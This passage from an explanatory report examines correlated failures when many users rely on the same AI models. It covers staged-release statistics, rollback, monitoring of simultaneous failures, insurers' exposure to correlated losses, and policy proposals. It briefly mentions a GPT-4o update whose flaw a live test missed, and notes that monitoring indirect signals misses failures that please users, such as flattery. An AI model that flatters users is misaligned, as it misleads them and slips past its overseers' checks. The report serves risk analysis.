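where r₁ and r₂ are the two models' average squared errors. If the second model's is 20% higher and s is 0.25, the move pays once λ exceeds 0.4.

Belgaid applied the formula to nine types of model and five cereal crops in Morocco, and allowed the average squared error to rise by at most 10%. The best allocation assigned the most accurate model to between 57% and 92% of the farms, depending on the crop, and lowered the calculated loss by between 11% and 42%.

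These percentages only illustrate the mechanism. Belgaid assumed the values of λ and s because they could not be estimated from the data, and measured accuracy against the output of an existing recommendation service, not against harvests. The benefit also depends on the models' common errors being independent. When Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5 between them, the reductions fell to between 1% and 16%, and at 0.95 they almost disappeared. Counting the models in use is therefore not enough to tell how well a region has spread its risk.

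### Training several models that rarely fail together

If different models help only when their errors differ, a developer might try to train models that make different errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer with a single dataset can produce k accurate models that rarely all misclassify the same person. They call a misclassification by all k models a conjunctive error.

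Whether it is worse for everyone to rely on one model depends on why the model makes a mistake about someone. If the mistake comes from the random seed, some models trained on the same data with new seeds will probably be right about that person. But if the training data contain no one like that person, every seed may produce the same mistake.

Cohen and colleagues' method requires a training procedure whose answers depend mostly on the seed and hardly on which examples happened to be in the dataset. More precisely, if the developer trains on two independent datasets with the same seed, the two models must disagree about any given person with a probability of at most η. Let q be the chance that one model misclassifies that person, and suppose that q is below one half. Then, for all but a fraction √η of possible datasets, the chance that k models trained with fresh seeds all misclassify the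 person is at most

(2q + √η)ᵏ.

In the proof, a seed is bad if it gives the wrong answer for most datasets. Since the overall error rate is q, at most a fraction 2q of seeds are bad. On a typical dataset, at most another fraction √η of seeds depart from their usual answer. Each fresh seed therefore fails with probability at most 2q + √η, and because the developer draws the seeds independently, these probabilities multiply.

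For example, if q is 5% and η is 0.0001, the probability that all three models fail is at most 0.13% on at least 99% of datasets. For truly independent models, it would be 0.0125%.

The guarantee requires a lot of data, because the amount needed to make a procedure this stable grows roughly with 1/η², which is 100 million in the example. Unless the developer needs stability for some other reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend the simpler method of training each model on separate data. With three times the data, the chance of a joint failure falls to q³ without any special training procedure.

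They also prove that new seeds can't replace missing data. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants belong to a group with an unusual career path. A random sample of 100 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them, and the developer would need about 460 to reduce that chance to 1%. If the sample includes none of them, all of the models may reject the whole group, however many the developer trains.

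The guarantee may not hold under distribution shift. An accurate procedure has a q below one half for most people from the training distribution, but q may be above one half for an unfamiliar input, in which case the formula gives no guarantee. The guarantee also covers only differences that arise in training, so a faulty server or system prompt shared by all k models could still make them fail together.

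### What to measure for each kind of harm

Each position in the dispute directs a validator to different evidence, and a model's error rate alone settles none of them.

| Position | What to measure | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing lowers the total quality of decisions (Kleinberg and Raghavan) | The combined value of all users' decisions, with a shared model and with separate ones | Results for users who compete for the same candidates |
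| The same people are shut out (Creel and Hellman) | The share of suitable people whom every decision-maker rejects | A way to link one person's results across users, and a separate measure of suitability |
| A quota fixes the number left out (Hedden and Raghavan) | Unfilled places, who is left out, and for how long | Final outcomes over several years, not only screening results |
| Shared errors add up (Belgaid) | The covariance between users' errors, including whether each error is too high or too low | Repeated measurements in different regions and seasons |
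| Models have the same blind spots (Cohen and colleagues) | The share of inputs on which all k models fail | The ability to retrain the models |

An employer that tests only its own hiring model can't make most of these measurements. Bommasani and colleagues could follow applicants across employers because pymetrics gave each person a single identifier. Without access to a vendor's records, a regulator would have to collect results from many employers and match them, which raises privacy questions.

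A developer can measure how often models fail together without help from its users. It can train one set of models on the same data with different seeds and another set on separate datasets, then count how often every model in a set fails on the same test input. If changing the data reduces these joint failures but changing the seed does not, the shared failures come from the dataset, and selling customers different versions trained on it would give them little protection.

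## Limiting the loss when many users fail together

Testing and a second model reduce the chance of a shared failure, but neither can rule out a common cause that has not occurred yet. Developers therefore also need ways to keep such a failure small. If an update raises each user's daily probability of failure by Δ, and m users have it for T days, it causes about m × T × Δ extra failures. The developer can limit m and T without knowing what the fault will be.

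### How many users a first stage needs

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and extends it to the rest only if the failure rate stays normal. Suppose the old version has a 0.1% chance of failing each user each day, and the developer observes the new one for 25,000 user-days (one user for one day). A harmless update would produce about 25 failures, and one that doubled the failure rate would produce about 50. If the developer halts the release at 38 failures, they will halt a harmless update about 1% of the time and catch the doubling about 97% of the time.

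More generally, let p₀ be the old failure rate and p₁ the new one. For a 1% chance of a false halt and a 95% chance of detection, the number of user-days needed is approximately

n = [2.33√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.64√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The approximation is slightly too low when failures are few, so the figures below allow for that. They assume an old failure rate of 0.1%.

| Failure rate with the update | User-days needed | Time needed with 10,000 users |
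|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 800 | 2 hours |
| 0.2% | about 24,000 | 2.4 days |
| 0.15% | about 80,000 | 8 days |
| 0.11% | about 1.6 million | over 5 months |

A first stage can therefore reveal a severe fault in hours, but a 10% rise in failures will usually go unnoticed. Among a million users, that rise means 100 more failures a day.

The calculation treats the old failure rate as known and constant. The rate might really be 0.08% on weekdays and 0.15% at weekends, which still averages 0.1%. A harmless update that went to 12,500 users on a Saturday and Sunday would then produce about 37.5 failures, so the developer would halt it about half the time. The developer can avoid this by choosing the first-stage users at random and comparing them with users who have the old version on the same days. A busy weekend or a news event then affects both groups, so the difference between them reflects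 the update.

Developers also have to decide what to count. If they count the wrong thing, a staged release gives false reassurance, as OpenAI's live test of the GPT-4o update did. But monitoring more kinds of failure separately makes false halts more likely. With 20 measures, each with a 1% chance of a false halt, a harmless update has about an 18% chance of being halted if the measures are independent.

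### What a small first stage saves

A smaller first stage doesn't reduce the number of failures before detection. To detect a doubling of the failure rate, the developer needs about 25,000 user-days, which 10,000 users supply in two and a half days and a million users in 36 minutes. Either way, about 25 extra failures occur.

The saving comes from the delay between detection and repair. If the developer needs N user-days to detect the fault and then R days to remove it, the number of extra failures is about

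Δ × (N + mR).

With Δ at 0.1% and a one-day rollback, a first stage of 10,000 users would have 25 + 10 = 35 extra failures, while a release to all million users would have 25 + 1,000 = 1,025. If the developer could restore the old version instantly, both would have 25 extra failures from this fault.

R also includes the time before anyone notices a failure. Users notice a garbled answer at once, but a taxpayer may not learn of a wrong deduction for months. By then every stage of the release would have finished, so the developer has to check a sample of answers for such errors during the first stage instead of waiting for complaints.

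### Faults that wait for an outside event

A staged release works well against faults that appear in ordinary use, because the first users meet them immediately, but it works badly against faults that only an outside event triggers. Suppose an update would make a model fail during a kind of power cut that occurs one day in 1,000. A two-week first stage has only a 1.4% chance of including such a day, whether 1% or 50% of users take part. For a 95% chance, the stage would have to last about 3,000 days, and a developer that releases a new version monthly would have replaced the model nearly a hundred times by then.

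Some faults appear only when many users have the new version. For example, a first stage of 1% would not have revealed the backlog of requests that stranded Waymo's taxis in San Francisco. Releasing in several steps, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, can let the developer see queues lengthen before everyone depends on the new version, but only if a similar surge in requests occurs during one of those steps. For rare events, developers still need the joint stress tests described earlier.

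### Rollback and older versions

Once a developer has found a fault in an update, the fastest repair is usually to restore the previous version. To do this, the developer needs to have kept the old parameters, system prompt and server settings together, and to have checked beforehand that the old version can read any data the new one writes. Restoring only the parameters would not have removed the faulty instruction from Claude Code's system prompt.

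Withdrawing an update doesn't always undo its effects. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not install the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Although the update didn't involve AI, an AI agent that corrupts its users' records would also leave damage that people have to repair by hand after the agent is withdrawn.

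A developer can also keep some users on the old version after the release is complete. These users provide a continuing comparison group, and the servers that run the old version can take over the others quickly. They may also escape an event that only the new version handles badly. With many users split equally between two versions, the variance of the share who fail is

p(1 − p) × (ρ + ρ′)/2,

where ρ is the failure correlation between two users of the same version and ρ′ the correlation between users of different versions. If the versions' failures are unrelated, the split halves the variance. If ρ′ equals ρ, it achieves nothing. Successive versions of a model often share training data, so a developer should expect a result between the two and can measure it by replaying past bad days with both versions.

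Keeping an old version available takes extra servers, and the old version lacks later security fixes. Without web search, it also knows less about recent events. A rollback doesn't help if the old version can't handle the event either. In a power cut, an operator needs a fallback that works for everyone, such as stopping safely without asking a person.

### Watching for users who fail in the same hour

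An average failure rate is a poor way to detect a short fault that affects many users at once. The 1,000 clinics each send one case an hour to a model with a 2.9% error rate. If a fault makes the model wrong for 100 of them during one hour, errors in that hour rise from about 29 to about 126. The month's error rate rises only from 2.90% to about 2.91%, which is within ordinary random variation.

An operator who counted the clinics with an error each hour, and set an alarm to sound when the count reached 50, would almost certainly detect this fault. If errors were otherwise independent, the alarm would sound by chance once or twice a year. In practice, the operator would have to set the threshold from past hourly counts.

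The operator should count distinct users, because one clinic with a faulty script could send the same bad case 100 times in an hour without any cause shared with other clinics. Separate counts for each version, region and supplier also help, because a fault that affects a tenth of the users can be hard to see in the total. If 50 clinics have errors and 40 of them received their update that morning, the operator can start by checking the update.

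Such monitoring needs quick evidence of failure, but the correct answers against which to check the model's outputs often arrive late or never. Operators can instead track indirect signs of failure, such as how often doctors override the model or customers repeat a question. They would miss failures that please the user, such as flattery.

No single clinic could see this pattern, because each would have one error that looked like bad luck. The developer, or an insurer that covered enough of the clinics, might see it.

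### Why a larger pool stops helping insurers

Insurance spreads a loss instead of preventing it. An insurer that sells many policies normally faces less uncertainty per policy than one that sells a few, because bad luck for some customers offsets good luck for others. Suppose the yearly loss on each of n equal policies has standard deviation σ, and the losses on any two have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the average loss per policy is

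σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As n grows, this falls towards σ√ρ and no further. It is the lender's formula again, with policies in place of loans.

| Number of policies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | σ | σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.14σ | 0.33σ |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ | 0.10σ | 0.32σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001σ | 0.10σ | 0.32σ |

With a correlation of 0.01, an insurer gains almost nothing by growing from 10,000 policies to a million.

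Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from an AI system. The insurer pays an average of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the annual total is about $10 million. If the correlation ρ between any two companies' losses is 0.01, it is about $100 million. This correlation could come from one bad year per century in which about 11% of the companies claim. The insurer would then pay about $90 million in an ordinary year and $1.09 billion in the bad one.

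To survive the bad year, the insurer needs about $1 billion on top of the $100 million it collects to cover average claims. If its investors want an extra 10% a year for putting that $1 billion at risk, this adds $100 million a year and doubles the price of every policy. Customers pay the extra because their losses may arrive together, even though their average losses have not changed.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that selling to different industries may not protect insurers if those industries rely on the same few models. A fault in one model could cause claims from hospitals, banks and schools in the same week. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), expects flaws in widely used models to cause losses that span industries and countries and are hard to predict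 with existing methods.

The Royal Gazette reports that Gallagher Re wants reinsurers to set aggregation limits, which cap the total loss they accept from one cause. In the example, the insurer could sell no more than 2,000 policies to companies that use any one model. If five models each had a bad year once a century, independently of each other, one of them would have a bad year about every 20 years, but that would add only about $200 million in claims. The chance of two models having a bad year in the same year would be about one in 1,000. The limit works only if the insurer knows which model each customer uses and the models' bad years don't share a cause.

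Aon, another broker, has also warned of losses that occur together. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, November 2026) reported Aon's concern about failures at major technology providers. A year earlier, Aon's Kevin Kalinich had said in the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

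### Concentration and correlation in the Zurich study

*The AI resilience challenge*, a report from 23 November 2026 by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, examines how AI losses spread between companies. According to Cueto, it distinguishes two mechanisms. Concentration means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic, even without a common provider or an outage.

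Both mechanisms produce a positive ρ. The study uses "correlation" only for the second, although a provider's outage also makes its customers' failures statistically correlated. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A company can reduce concentration by switching to a provider with different suppliers, but the new provider's model may still make the same mistakes.

Concentration is also easier to find than correlation, because a company can ask its suppliers whose models and servers they use. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that correlation may become visible only when complaints, claims or lawsuits accumulate at different companies. An insurer could spot such a cluster before its customers did, but only after the damage had happened.

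The study is based on 50 interviews between July and September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It is good evidence of what worries a large insurer, but as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out, it does not measure how often systemic AI failures occur or what they cost. The experiments in which different models chose the same wrong answers are stronger evidence for the second mechanism, though they do not show how large the resulting claims would be.

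The researchers also sorted risks into four zones, based on how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. The zones range from limited losses that existing policies can in principle cover to systemic losses whose size and causes hardly anyone could determine in advance. The zones don't include probabilities, so an insurer can't use them to set a price, but they do suggest ways to make a risk easier to insure. For instance, if a developer records which version answered each request, investigators can more easily trace a shared fault to its cause.

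Zurich advises companies to map their dependencies beyond direct suppliers, limit what AI systems may do, and test whether they can override a system or continue without it. But limits for each user do not cap the total loss. If 100,000 companies each let an agent pay out $1,000 a day, one faulty update could still misdirect $100 million in a day. To prevent that, a bank or payment company would need to limit the combined payments of all agents running the same version.

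### Insurers' withdrawal and four proposals

Some American insurers are preparing to stop covering AI-related damage under their ordinary policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. An insurer may never use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained one but said it had no current plans to apply it.

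Other evidence suggests a milder response. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* summarizes an Aon report that found changes in policy wording and some new products. These accounts are compatible because an insurer can exclude AI from a general liability policy and still cover some of the same risk elsewhere. Specialist AI cover exists, but CSIS puts its upper limits at $25–50 million per customer.

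An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the loss with the user, who often can't recover it from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

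CSIS identifies missing information as the most basic obstacle. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, for what purpose or with what controls. The paper makes four proposals:

1. The US standards agency NIST should build a database of AI incidents, modelled on the confidential reporting system for aviation.
2. The association of state insurance regulators, the NAIC, should convene a federal and state working group before the current exclusions become standard.
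3. Congress should prepare a federal backstop, in which the government pays part of any correlated loss too large for private insurers.
4. Governments should license independent organisations to verify companies' AI controls, and speed up work on the standards that these organisations would check.

The database could supply the counts that insurers need to estimate ρ, but only if each report includes the model, its version and the time of the failure. Without those details, an analyst could not tell whether 500 incidents came from 500 separate faults or one bad update.

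Verification has a similar gap. If 1,000 companies rely on the same model, an inspector could approve each company's controls separately and their losses would be as correlated as before. Inspectors would also have to record shared dependencies. The NAIC's December 2023 guidance on AI sets expectations for testing and governance, but it applies to insurers' own AI systems, not to those of the companies they insure.

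The United States provided government backstops for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain helped create a terrorism pool in 1993. CSIS acknowledges that AI fits the nuclear example badly. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. Officials would first have to decide whether thousands of scattered claims came from one event. A backstop would also weaken developers' incentive to prevent such events, unless the government required safeguards such as staged releases in return.

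Researchers disagree about whether insurers can make their customers safer. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that cyber insurers improved security by asking for specific controls and charging less to companies that had them. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that found nearly the opposite. In that study, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. CSIS accepts this finding and wants verification and incident data in place before the AI market matures. Even good controls at each customer would not stop a bad update from the developer, so insurers would also need to influence how developers release their models.

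### One repair for everyone

One advantage of relying on a single model is that, once someone finds a fault, the developer can correct it for every user at once. Suppose a weakness causes 1,000 extra failures a day among a million users. If they all use one model and its developer corrects the weakness after two days, there are 2,000 extra failures in total. If the users are instead divided equally among ten models with the same weakness, and the ten developers correct it after 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 days, the total is 11,000.

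The advantage is greatest for weaknesses that all the models share, because dividing users among several models gives little protection against them. It is smallest for a bad update, which would have reached only a tenth of the users if there had been ten developers.

A correction is also an update, so it can introduce a new fault for everyone. Testing it in a first stage for two and a half days reduces that risk but leaves most users with the old fault during that time. Suppose a correction has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would cause 100,000 failures if everyone received it at once, and that a first stage would catch the fault. The first stage then prevents 2,000 failures on average. If the existing fault causes more than 800 failures a day, waiting causes more failures than it prevents, and the developer should release the correction immediately. A developer who would rather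 accept many small losses than risk one very bad day might still wait.

Neither approach helps people the fault has already harmed. Actuarial Review cites researcher Tom Johansmeyer's argument that cyber incidents are reversible, so their potential losses are more limited than those from other systemic risks. In the same article, Jess Fung of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter points out that some AI mishaps have caused irreparable damage. A lender can reconsider applications that a faulty model rejected, but correcting a diagnostic model doesn't help a patient whose disease has already progressed too far to treat.

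An operator can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If a bank holds agents' payments for 24 hours, and the developer discovers a fault within that time, the bank can cancel the wrong payments before any money leaves. The delay slows payments for every customer, even on ordinary days. It also has to be longer than the developer takes to notice a fault, which was about three days for the GPT-4o update.
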